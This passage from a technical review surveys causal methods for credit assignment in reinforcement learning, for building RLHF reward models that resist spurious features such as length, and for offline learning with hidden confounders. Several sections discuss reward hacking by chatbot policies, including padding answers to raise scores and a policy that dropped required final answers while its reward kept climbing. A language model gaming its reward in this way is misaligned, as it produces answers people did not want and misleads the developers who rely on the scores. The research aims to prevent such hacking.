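Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to 0 wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can affect the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. If the potential is 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, picking it up gives a reward of $\gamma$. Dropping it one step later gives $-1$, discounted to $-\gamma$, so the two rewards cancel.

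Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can lead to a suboptimal policy without further assumptions about the MDP.

A causal graph can suggest which variables to include in the potential: those on a directed path to the final reward, such as holding the key. A designer could also estimate a potential from logged data, if hidden common causes do not distort the estimate. The choice of potential affects only how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. A potential is therefore a first guess that later data can correct. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, but already having that function would make training unnecessary.

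### Moving the reward itself

Shaping leaves the original reward at the end of the episode, while return redistribution spreads it across the episode's steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) made this approach well known. It trains a network to read an episode step by step and predict the final reward, then gives each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction.

Suppose the prediction is 0.2 after the first step, 0.5 once the agent has the key and 0.9 once the door is open, and the agent then reaches the goal and scores 1. The four instalments are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the original reward of 1. If the instalments add up to the original reward in every episode, every policy has the same expected total as before, so the best policy is unchanged.

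The instalments do not have to be well chosen for that argument to work. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal instalment is the difference between consecutive Q-values. The agent can then expect nothing further from the future, and it can judge an action by its average immediate reward. Poor instalments slow learning down. (The theorem is about which policy is best, and does not guarantee that the algorithm finds it.)

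*Beyond Temporal Proximity* redistributes the reward over a graph without changing the total. Its algorithm starts at the rewarded event and passes the reward back to the events that explain it, then to the events that explain those. It stops at a maximum depth, at an event with no eligible predecessor, or when the amount left is too small to pass on.

Keeping the total reward equal is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only without discounting. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* allows the learning algorithm to discount the redistributed rewards, which can change the best policy. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and two plans give rewards of 1 and 1.2 at step 10, the second plan is better. But if redistribution moves the first plan's reward to step 1 and leaves the second's at step 10, their discounted values are 1 and 0.46, and the agent will prefer the first plan. RUDDER avoids this by assuming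 $\gamma = 1$.

### Learning a reward for every step

RUDDER's network does not show why a step received its share of the reward. In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhang, Du and colleagues proposed a causal version called Generative Return Decomposition (GRD). They assume that each step has an unobserved reward $r_t$ and that the observed return $R$ is the discounted sum of these rewards.

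Their graph has a node for each state variable, each part of the action and the hidden reward at every step. States and actions may have arrows to the next state and to the current reward, and all the rewards have arrows to $R$. In equations,

$$s_{i,t+1} = f\big(C^{s\to s}_{\cdot,i} \odot s_t,\; C^{a\to s}_{\cdot,i} \odot a_t,\; \epsilon_{s,i,t}\big),$$
$$r_t = g\big(C^{s\to r} \odot s_t,\; C^{a\to r} \odot a_t,\; \epsilon_{r,t}\big), \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t.$$

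Each $C$ is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the variables element by element ($\odot$). A one means that the arrow exists, and a zero removes the variable from the equation.

GRD learns the masks along with everything else:

1. For each possible arrow it keeps a probability that the arrow exists. During training it draws the masks at random from these probabilities, and when it uses the model it keeps the arrows that are more likely than not.
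2. A reward network predicts $\hat r_t$ from the unmasked variables. Its training minimises the squared difference between $R$ and the discounted sum of the predictions.
3. A second network learns to predict each next-state variable, and a penalty on arrows pushes the masks towards zero.
4. A standard RL algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r_t$ instead of the delayed reward. The policy sees only state variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables.

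Individual rewards can be recovered from totals because different episodes contain different mixtures of steps. If three walks and one stretch earn a total reward of 7, and one walk and three stretches earn 5, then a walk is worth 2 and a stretch 1. Liu and colleagues match sums in a similar way to divide ADAPT's weekly reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the hidden rewards, the masks and the functions $f$ and $g$ are identifiable, meaning that the observed data determine them. The result assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, fully observed states and actions, no hidden confounders, no effects within a time step, and a graph that does not change over time. The proof also assumes additive, independent noise, and finds the reward function by regression with a penalty on large weights.

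Such a regression always has a solution, even when the data cannot separate the steps' contributions. If every day had two walks, two stretches and a total reward of 6, the regression would assign about 1.5 to each walk and each stretch, and the agent would not learn to prefer walking. So in practice, identifiability also requires sufficiently varied behaviour in the data.

The experiments used eight simulated robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot received one reward at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Averaged over five runs, GRD beat three variants of earlier redistribution methods on all eight tasks. It scored about 15,000 points on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and 6,500 on Ant, compared with 6,000. The experiments did not test the assumption that the final reward is the sum of per-step rewards, because the tasks were built that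 way.

The penalty on arrows needed careful tuning. On Swimmer, after a million steps, GRD scored 159 with no penalty on arrows from state to reward and 262 (standard deviation 94) with the best penalty. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the score to 158, because GRD kept only 17% of those arrows and lost variables that mattered.

### Replaying an episode with other actions

A high reward can follow an action by luck. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) try to separate luck from skill by asking what would have happened in the same episode if the agent had acted differently.

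Their algorithm picks some steps of a recorded episode and replaces the action at each with a fresh draw from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own current policy. It then replays the episode from the start, reusing the recorded reward and next state while the state and action match the recording, and drawing new ones from a simulator where they differ. The recorded return minus the replayed return is the joint contribution of the replaced actions.

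Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, to divide joint contributions among individual actions. An action's Shapley value is the reward lost when it is replaced with a baseline action, averaged over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced one at a time. Suppose success requires both taking the key and opening the door, and the baseline does neither. Replacing either action first loses the whole reward, and replacing the other then loses nothing more. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. An episode of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ sets of actions to replace, so the algorithm samples a few.

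The method does not need a graph of the state variables, but it does need a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. A health app, for example, cannot return a user to an earlier state. The method must also assume which random outcomes stay the same in the replay, because no data can show how a coin would have landed after a different action. Li and colleagues assume independent noise for each step and each state-action pair. They illustrate the benefit with a reward of 100 times a coin toss plus 1 for the right action, where comparing actions under the same toss gives an effect of exactly 1. But their replay rule would toss the coin again once the action changed, so noise cancels only at steps where the replay has the same state and action as the recording.

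Li and colleagues prove that, on average, their credits push the policy in the same direction as the original reward, and conclude that the best policy stays the same. This result depends on holding the baseline fixed during each update. If the baseline changed along with the policy, the credits would add up to zero on average for every policy, good or bad.

Tests compared the method with ten others in small artificial environments. In SkillLuck, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. Without added noise, several other methods did as well or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, the method beat them all. In another test, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise was larger. The method succeeded in every run, while two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, succeeded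 in about 58% and 5% of runs.

The Combinatorial Lock requires a series of correct actions while offering a smaller immediate reward at every step. Each run started with one successful episode in memory. Only the new method with extra practice on high-credit episodes worked beyond 10 steps. It needed fewer episodes than the others, but it simulated 16 replays per episode, so it did not save computation overall. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and MuJoCo for later.

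### Recognising when the reward is out of reach

An agent can sometimes save time by learning early that it will get no reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduced diagrams for this kind of knowledge. Unlike an arrow in an SCM, which stands for an equation, an arrow in these diagrams means that whenever the first statement about a sequence of events is true, the second is too.

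*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) combines the diagrams with reward machines. A reward machine is a small set of task stages, such as "has coffee", with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In the paper's main example, an agent must bring coffee or soda to an office. Either drink earns 1, but the coffee machine spoils the coffee 10% of the time, which reduces its reward to 0.1. The soda is behind a one-way door, and a flower pot that the agent must not touch blocks the only route from there to the office. The diagram encodes the fact that after getting the soda, the agent cannot reach the office before it meets the flower pot.

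The algorithm translates the diagram into a second machine that tracks whether a sequence of events is still possible, and runs the two machines together. It computes the best and worst future reward from each combined stage, ignoring impossible sequences. If both are zero, the agent's actions can no longer affect its reward, so the algorithm ends the episode. An agent that picks up the soda therefore starts a new episode immediately instead of wandering behind the door.

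Corazza and colleagues prove that learning still converges to the best policy for the original task, provided every possible sequence of events obeys the diagram. In four small grid worlds, their agent learned faster than one that used only the reward machine. When they added a redundant rule that made the combined machine five times larger, the agent learned just as fast.

### Which mistakes change the best policy?

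| Method | Only slows learning | Can change the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A poor potential | A potential other than zero where episodes end |
| Return redistribution | Credit for the wrong steps | Totals that do not match, or discounting after the move |
| GRD | Superfluous arrows | Missing arrows, hidden state, or a return that is not a sum of per-step rewards |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | Noise that does not cancel | A wrong simulator |
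| Temporal diagrams | Redundant rules | A false rule |

In GRD, whether per-step rewards can add up to the return can depend on whether the state is fully observed. Suppose a user has two chances to walk each day, takes each with probability one half, and the return is 1 if they walk at least once. If the state does not record earlier walks, no per-step reward can add up to this return. The best fit gives 0.5 more reward to a step with a walk than to one without, and predicts totals of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two walks. If each walk requires a prompt, and each prompt carries a penalty of 0.2, one prompt a day is best, but the agent will send two. Adding "has already walked today" to the state fixes this, because the first walk can then receive a reward of 1 and the second 0. A designer can detect the error by comparing predicted and actual totals, which here are 1.25 and 1 on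 days with two walks.

A false rule in a temporal diagram is harder to notice. If someone removes the flower pot and the diagram stays the same, the agent will settle for coffee, which earns 0.91 on average, although soda would earn 1. One successful trip with soda would disprove the rule, but the agent never makes one because the algorithm ends the episode as soon as the agent picks up the soda.

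## Can a causal graph keep a reward model from rewarding the wrong features?

No instrument measures how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers ask people to compare answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns from the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weak point is that the reward model may learn to reward features that accompany good answers but don't make them good, such as length.

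### Learning a reward from comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that a person preferred and the answer $y_l$ that they rejected. The reward model gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

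A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

This loss does not depend on why people preferred an answer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can get 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The best model that uses only length gives the longer answer a reward about 1.39 points higher. That lowers the loss from 0.69, the value when both answers get the same reward, to 0.50.

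The chatbot's policy $\pi$ then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalises it for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If length raises the score, padding is an easy way to earn reward. A policy that gets high scores without doing what people wanted is engaged in reward hacking.

A feature that predicts quality well can be a bad thing to reward, because seeing a feature's value is different from setting it. Length may be a sign of quality in the training data because careful writers produce answers that are both good and long. Once a policy sets the length, length no longer indicates quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden variable that raises both the quality and the length of an answer, and a reward model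 that receives the length and a noisy measurement of the quality.

With invented numbers, let the hidden variable have variance 1, and let quality, length and the measurement each add separate noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of quality is then

$$0.6 \times \text{measured quality} + 0.2 \times \text{length},$$

although length has no effect on quality. If the model could measure quality exactly, the weight on length would be zero. So the model uses length to make up for what it cannot judge, and a policy that adds 10 units of padding gains 2 points. More data of the same kind would only estimate the 0.2 more precisely. In the paper's simulation, a statistical adjustment for length brings its weight to about zero, but somebody has to know that length is the feature to adjust for.

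### Pairing answers with the wrong prompt

RRM, short for robust reward model, is designed to remove such features without needing a list of them. Its causal graph has a prompt $X$, two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, a preference label $C$, and two summary variables, $S$ and $A$. The contextual signal $S$ describes how much better one response suits the prompt than the other, so it depends on the prompt and both responses. The artifact $A$ depends only on the responses, and could be length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. The graph has an arrow from $S$ to $C$, but whether there is also an arrow from $A$ to $C$ is an open question.

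Ordinary preference data cannot always show which of the two graphs is correct. Suppose better answers are always longer in exact proportion, so that $A = S$. The scores $2S$ and $S + A$ then agree on every training pair and differ only when somebody pads an answer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues use this extreme case to prove that the two graphs are not always distinguishable.

If there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$, the signal d-separates them, so the artifact should carry no information about the label once $S$ is known. The responses d-separate them as well. (That second condition is empty for an artifact like length, which the text of the responses fixes completely.) RRM builds extra training examples in which these independences hold. It shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses to other prompts. Those six responses form 15 pairs:

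- one original pair, which keeps its human label
- eight pairs of an on-topic and an off-topic response, in which the on-topic response wins
- six pairs of off-topic responses, which count as ties.

A model that counts tokens now fails on about half of the eight mixed pairs and on nearly all of the ties.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues state as a proposition that training on these examples leaves no arrow from artifact to label. This is too strong as a claim about the trained network. A network could learn to choose the longer response only when both are on topic. It would then label every added example correctly and still get its 80% on the originals. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks learn that rule.

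The experiments started with 700,000 preference pairs and Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google language model. To save computation, the researchers kept only added examples on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong, for a total of 2.4 million. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known winners, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, and the researchers suspect that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

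They also tested what a chatbot learns from the scores, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without an RL loop. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, while its average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. After a correction for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The ties contributed little, since without them the corrected win rate was still 51.7% and the score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher.

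### Editing one attribute at a time

An off-topic response is easy to reject in a comparison. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method that creates harder comparisons. Its causal graph divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The graph assumes that the true reward is independent of the spurious attributes given the question and the causal attributes.

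CROME uses a language model, which the paper calls the oracle, to list the causal attributes for a question. The oracle then rewrites answers to change one of these attributes at a time. For example, it might make a good answer less accurate or a bad one clearer. CROME pairs each rewrite with its original as a training example in which the better answer is known.

An edit rarely changes one thing only, and a clearer answer is often a longer one. CROME therefore also takes pairs of answers, including the edited ones, and places them under an unrelated question, where they count as a tie. With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, the full loss is

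$$-\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 if they differ by 2 points. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

The ties don't show which attribute mattered under the original question. Suppose a clear, long answer beats an unclear, short one when both are on topic, and the two tie when both are off topic. A model that rewards on-topic clarity fits these labels, and so does a model that rewards on-topic length. Only a pair in which the clearer answer is the shorter one can distinguish the two models. CROME produces some pairs of this kind, because the oracle sometimes lists conciseness as a causal attribute and shortens an answer to improve it.

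Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. The table gives accuracy for reward models that compare two answers directly, built on Gemma-2-9B-IT:

| Test | Ordinary model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench (RewardBench with harmless changes, such as paraphrases) | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

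CROME does slightly worse on pairs from its own training source, as expected of a model that no longer relies on a cue that works in the training data. The gains were more uneven with Bradley-Terry models. CROME averaged 85.5% on RewardBench, against 83.5% for RRM, but scored about 3 points lower than RRM on difficult chat questions.

In the ablations, every version with ties beat the version with edited pairs alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched that of the preferred one. Replacing Gemini with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B-IT, reduced CROME's advantage over RRM by half on RewardBench and by 60% on reWordBench. This drop suggests that a good part of CROME's strength comes from the oracle. CROME still beat RRM, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that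 its strength goes beyond the oracle's knowledge.

### Penalising a link with length

Both methods so far change the data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, change the loss instead. They want a reward model with counterfactual invariance. If $Z$ is a spurious attribute and $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been with $Z = z$, the score should satisfy

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

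Nobody can observe the same answer at two lengths, and it is hard to write a faithful 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a consequence of invariance that they read off their causal graph, namely that the score is statistically independent of $Z$. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty whenever the distribution of scores differs between bins:

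$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The same penalty works for flattery or any other attribute the designer can name and measure.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition, so a model can satisfy it and still react to the length of individual answers. A worse problem arises when length and quality have a common cause, because independence is then not even necessary. In the earlier example with invented numbers, true quality does not respond to length at all, yet the two have a correlation of 0.5. The only linear scores that depend on quality and are independent of length are multiples of

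$$\text{quality} - 0.5 \times \text{length}.$$

A large penalty would turn a bias towards long answers into a bias against them. Wang and colleagues also propose applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which should reduce the problem because it lets preferred answers be longer on average.

### Splitting the representation

Having to name the spurious attribute in advance is a serious limitation, because a policy may exploit one that nobody thought of. Correcting one attribute may also make the policy exploit another, as the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to have the network itself learn to separate causal from non-causal features. Their method, CausalRM, encodes a language model's vector $h$ for a prompt and answer as two shorter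 vectors, a causal part $z^c$ with 128 numbers and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ with 512. Only $z^c$ contributes to the reward.

Training combines the following terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathrm{KL}(z^{nc}) - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from $z^c$.
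- The two KL terms put a price on the information that each part carries.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts together, which stops the network from throwing information away.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small predictor that tries to guess human preferences from $z^{nc}$. The adversary learns to lower this loss while the encoder learns to raise it, so that $z^{nc}$ ends up with little information about preferences.

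It is not obvious that this should work, because spurious attributes also predict preferences in the training data. The first term therefore pushes them into the causal part, and the adversary pushes them out of the non-causal part. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation. Their theorem assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious factors vary, and that the distribution of the learned causal part is the same in all of them. The loss has no term that enforces the second condition.

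The experiments are more encouraging than this argument suggests. In one test, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When they added the phrase at random to 30% of test answers, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty, which was given information about the phrase.

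CausalRM's average scores for answers to mathematics problems varied less with length than those of two other methods. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length. Without the adversary, CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13. This adversary clearly helps, although it is unclear from the loss why training against it should remove spurious features in particular.

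### Guessing the prompt from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the link between the prompt's intention and the reward. In its causal graph, the intention and a separate artifact both affect the answer, but only the intention comes from the prompt. If an answer addresses its prompt, one should be able to guess the prompt from the answer.

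Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to do this. The training data contain 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. Padding and flattery vary among the four answers while the intention stays the same, so the decoder has reason to ignore the former. It predicts an embedding of the prompt, a vector that represents its meaning, and the squared error $s(x,y)$ measures how badly an answer fits. CARP then trains the reward model with the loss

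$$-\log \sigma\big((r_w - r_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

Suppose the preferred answer needs a total lead of 2 points to match the data, and it fits the prompt better, with $k(s_w - s_l) = -1$. The reward model must then learn a lead of 3. In effect, it learns the ordinary reward minus $k \cdot s$.

The decoder is good at ignoring style. It gave the better fit to an original answer rather than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But between preferred and rejected answers it chose correctly only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the fit score complements human labels instead of repeating them. However, their explanation of why it helps assumes that preferred answers usually fit the prompt better, for which 48.7% is poor support. (In the reward model's own training data, preferred answers did fit slightly better.)

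With Gemma-2-9B-it, CARP's accuracy on RewardBench was 86.8%, compared with 83.2% for an ordinary reward model and 85.9% for RRM. With the 2-billion-parameter version, RRM scored higher than CARP, 75.5% to 74.5%. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to a Bradley-Terry model, so the RRM they tested differs slightly from the original.

CARP favours answers that fit the prompt, which is a weakness when the prompt asks for help with a crime, because the right answer is a refusal and a refusal fits badly. Lu and colleagues switch the extra term off when the preferred answer fits much worse than the rejected one, but accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model. They also warn that the score can favour an answer that is on topic but false.

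### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chatbot?

Accuracy on preference pairs shows how well a reward model judges answers that already exist. A policy in training looks for new answers with high scores, and may find ones unlike anything in the test set. Yang and colleagues measured both, by training language models with the RL algorithm PPO on the scores of four reward models. The figures below are averages over five mathematics datasets that were not used in training:

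| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Correct final answers after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The language model got 80.0% of answers right before RL. The reward models' accuracy on pairs (middle column) did not predict how good their policies would be. GoalRM, which trains its representation to distinguish good from bad outcomes, was the least accurate on pairs but produced the second-best policy. InfoRM, which limits information in a single representation, was almost as accurate as the ordinary model but ruined its policy, which began to leave out the final answer in the required format while its reward kept rising.

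In open-ended dialogue, a language model judged the CausalRM policy better than the ordinary one in 51% of comparisons on new datasets and worse in 16%. Compared with GoalRM, it judged CausalRM better in 32% and worse in 18%, and the rest were ties. Two other judges gave similar results. The mathematics results are stronger evidence, because mathematics problems have right answers, while language model judges may share some of the biases under study.

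The other methods have had weaker tests of behaviour. RRM used DPO and best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-N is a weak test because the reward model can only choose among answers that the language model already writes. The 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tested CROME only with best-of-N, and the 2026 version also reports gains with DPO. CARP used best-of-8, where the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9% and the raw win rate did not change.

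Selecting from more answers made a chatbot less safe, both with CROME and with an ordinary reward model. Srivastava and colleagues gave a language model harmful requests and had each reward model select from increasing numbers of answers. With CROME, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.2% with two answers to 39.4% with 32. With the ordinary reward model, it rose from 32.8% to 42.1%. CROME was safer at every number of answers tested.

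### Who decides which attributes are spurious?

All of these methods assume that attributes divide into causal and spurious ones, but they use "spurious" for two different situations. In the simulation with a hidden common cause, length has no effect on what people prefer. But Liu, Xiong and colleagues also describe human raters as biased towards long answers, and Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from the spurious attribute to the human label. If raters choose an answer because it is long, length causes the label, and a correct causal graph of the labelling process includes that arrow. Removing the effect of length from the reward model then means deciding that the raters were wrong to favour long answers.

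An experiment can distinguish these situations by showing raters the same content at two lengths. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to isolate content from verbosity and use them to train the reward model. Comparisons like these could show whether length influences raters, but not whether it should.

Format should sometimes affect the reward. One example prompt in the 2026 CROME paper asks for a table of two causes of global warming, so an answer in the wrong format fails the request. RRM's graph can handle this case because the value of a table depends on the prompt and therefore belongs to the contextual signal. But RRM has difficulty with qualities that matter under every prompt, such as accuracy. It labels two off-topic answers as a tie even if only one of them makes a false claim about vaccines.

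CROME leaves the oracle to decide which attributes are causally relevant. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version, where they describe the attributes as ones that are causally relevant "or the oracle deems to be", and call their graph conceptual. Wang and colleagues define "true" causality in a footnote as what the user believes to be true. Yang and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that dividing factors into two kinds is standard in causal RL, but they concede that recovering true causes from preference data alone is an open problem.

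People also disagree about what makes a good answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists differences between users, and confounding by user-specific factors, among the obstacles to reward models that generalise. For example, if experts ask most of the technical questions and like brief answers, a reward model may learn that technical answers should be brief. A beginner who asks the same question then gets an answer they cannot follow. No single list of causal attributes for that question can be right for both users, because brevity makes the answer better for the expert and worse for the beginner.

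The assumption that a language model can change one attribute alone is easier to examine. In CROME's global warming example, the model made an answer more accurate by expanding it. Srivastava and colleagues accept that perfect isolation is difficult and say that imperfect edits can introduce noise. But if most improvements also add length, the edits create a new correlation between length and quality, which does not average out as noise would. Their theoretical guarantee excludes this case by assuming that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. Part of their response is to include pairs of answers that are treated as tied because the question is unrelated to both, which requires no rewriting.

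To test for length bias, Lu and colleagues have a language model lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. They compare these two versions because both carry the marks of rewriting, which partly controls for the effect of rewriting itself. The ordinary reward model scored the same version higher about three times in four, while CARP was close to even.

Edits are cleaner in mathematics because the final answer is a separate piece of text. Yang and colleagues replaced correct final answers with wrong ones and changed nothing else. The score fell in 86% of cases with CausalRM, 65% with the ordinary reward model and 29% with InfoRM. InfoRM's low rate would have been a warning sign of its failure before any RL took place, but the test requires an attribute that everyone agrees is causal and that can be changed without altering the rest of the text.

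## What can be learned from logged data with hidden common causes?

Reward models are trained on comparisons, which record people's choices. Many RL agents also learn from records because they cannot experiment freely, for example on hospital patients. Learning a policy from a fixed dataset is called offline RL, and the policy that produced the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy used information that the dataset omits, an agent may reach a wrong conclusion that more data will not correct.

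For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin $U$, looks at it, and picks action 0 or 1 to match. The reward is 1 if the action matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The dataset lists actions and rewards but not the coin. Every recorded reward is 1, so each action appears to be worth 1. An agent that cannot see the coin will match it half the time, whichever action it takes, so the true value of each action is 0.5.

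### Why an agent's own data is different

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that this problem does not arise when an agent learns from its own exploration. The agent chooses each action by applying its policy to what it has observed, perhaps with the help of a random number. It has therefore observed every cause of its action that could also affect the reward. Schulte and Poupart call this action sufficiency. If $O$ contains all the direct causes of the action, then

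$$P(R \mid O, A=a) = P(R \mid O, do(a)).$$

This follows from d-separation. Any non-causal path from the action to the reward begins with an arrow into the action, so the variable next to the action on that path is one of its direct causes. That variable is the middle of a chain or a fork, so conditioning on it blocks the path.

Their main example is a footballer who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The shot goes in if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured. Each player is healthy with probability one half. Players who learn from their own shots know whether they are healthy, and correctly find that when they are, half their close-range shots score. A coach who studies match records without health data also sees half the close-range shots go in. But if the coach told everyone near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would score, because half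 the players would be injured. The error carries over to the value function. For a policy that shoots half the time when close to the goal, the coach would calculate a value of 1/3, but the true value is 1/6.

An agent can safely reuse its earlier experience, even from a policy it has since abandoned, as long as it still has the observations behind those actions. Another person's data is also safe if it includes everything that person could see. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, which first trained on games between Go masters, where everything relevant is on the board. Drone footage is riskier training data for a self-driving car, because human drivers brake when they see the tail lights of the car ahead, and the footage does not show those lights.

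The argument can fail even for an agent's own data when a recorded action has a cause that the learner cannot observe. For example, a designer may shrink the dataset by deleting a variable that the policy used. A policy with memory may depend on an observation from an hour ago, while the learning algorithm uses only the latest one. (Schulte and Poupart's theorem covers this case only if the algorithm, like the theorem, conditions on the agent's beliefs as well as its current observation.) Or a nurse may cancel some of the agent's suggestions after seeing that a patient is tired, and the dataset may record only what the patient received.

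Schulte and Poupart also exclude questions asked in hindsight, such as "I shot and missed, but would a pass have led to a goal?" Answering these requires a structural causal model even when the agent gathered all the data itself.

### What the logs still determine

Let $R(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would produce on a given occasion, whether or not anyone took it. Its average has two parts:

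$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)] = P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] + P(\neg a)\,\mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid \neg a],$$

where $\neg a$ means that the decision-maker chose something else. The logs give everything except the last average. In the football example, the players near the goal who shot scored half the time. Those who did not shoot were injured and would never have scored. The average is 1/4, but the coach has no way to see the zero.

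If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the missing average does too. In the coin example, each action occurs half the time and earns 1 whenever it occurs, so its value is at least $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ and at most $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. The interval [0.5, 1] is called a no-assumption bound. The approach is called partial identification and goes back to the economist Charles Manski.

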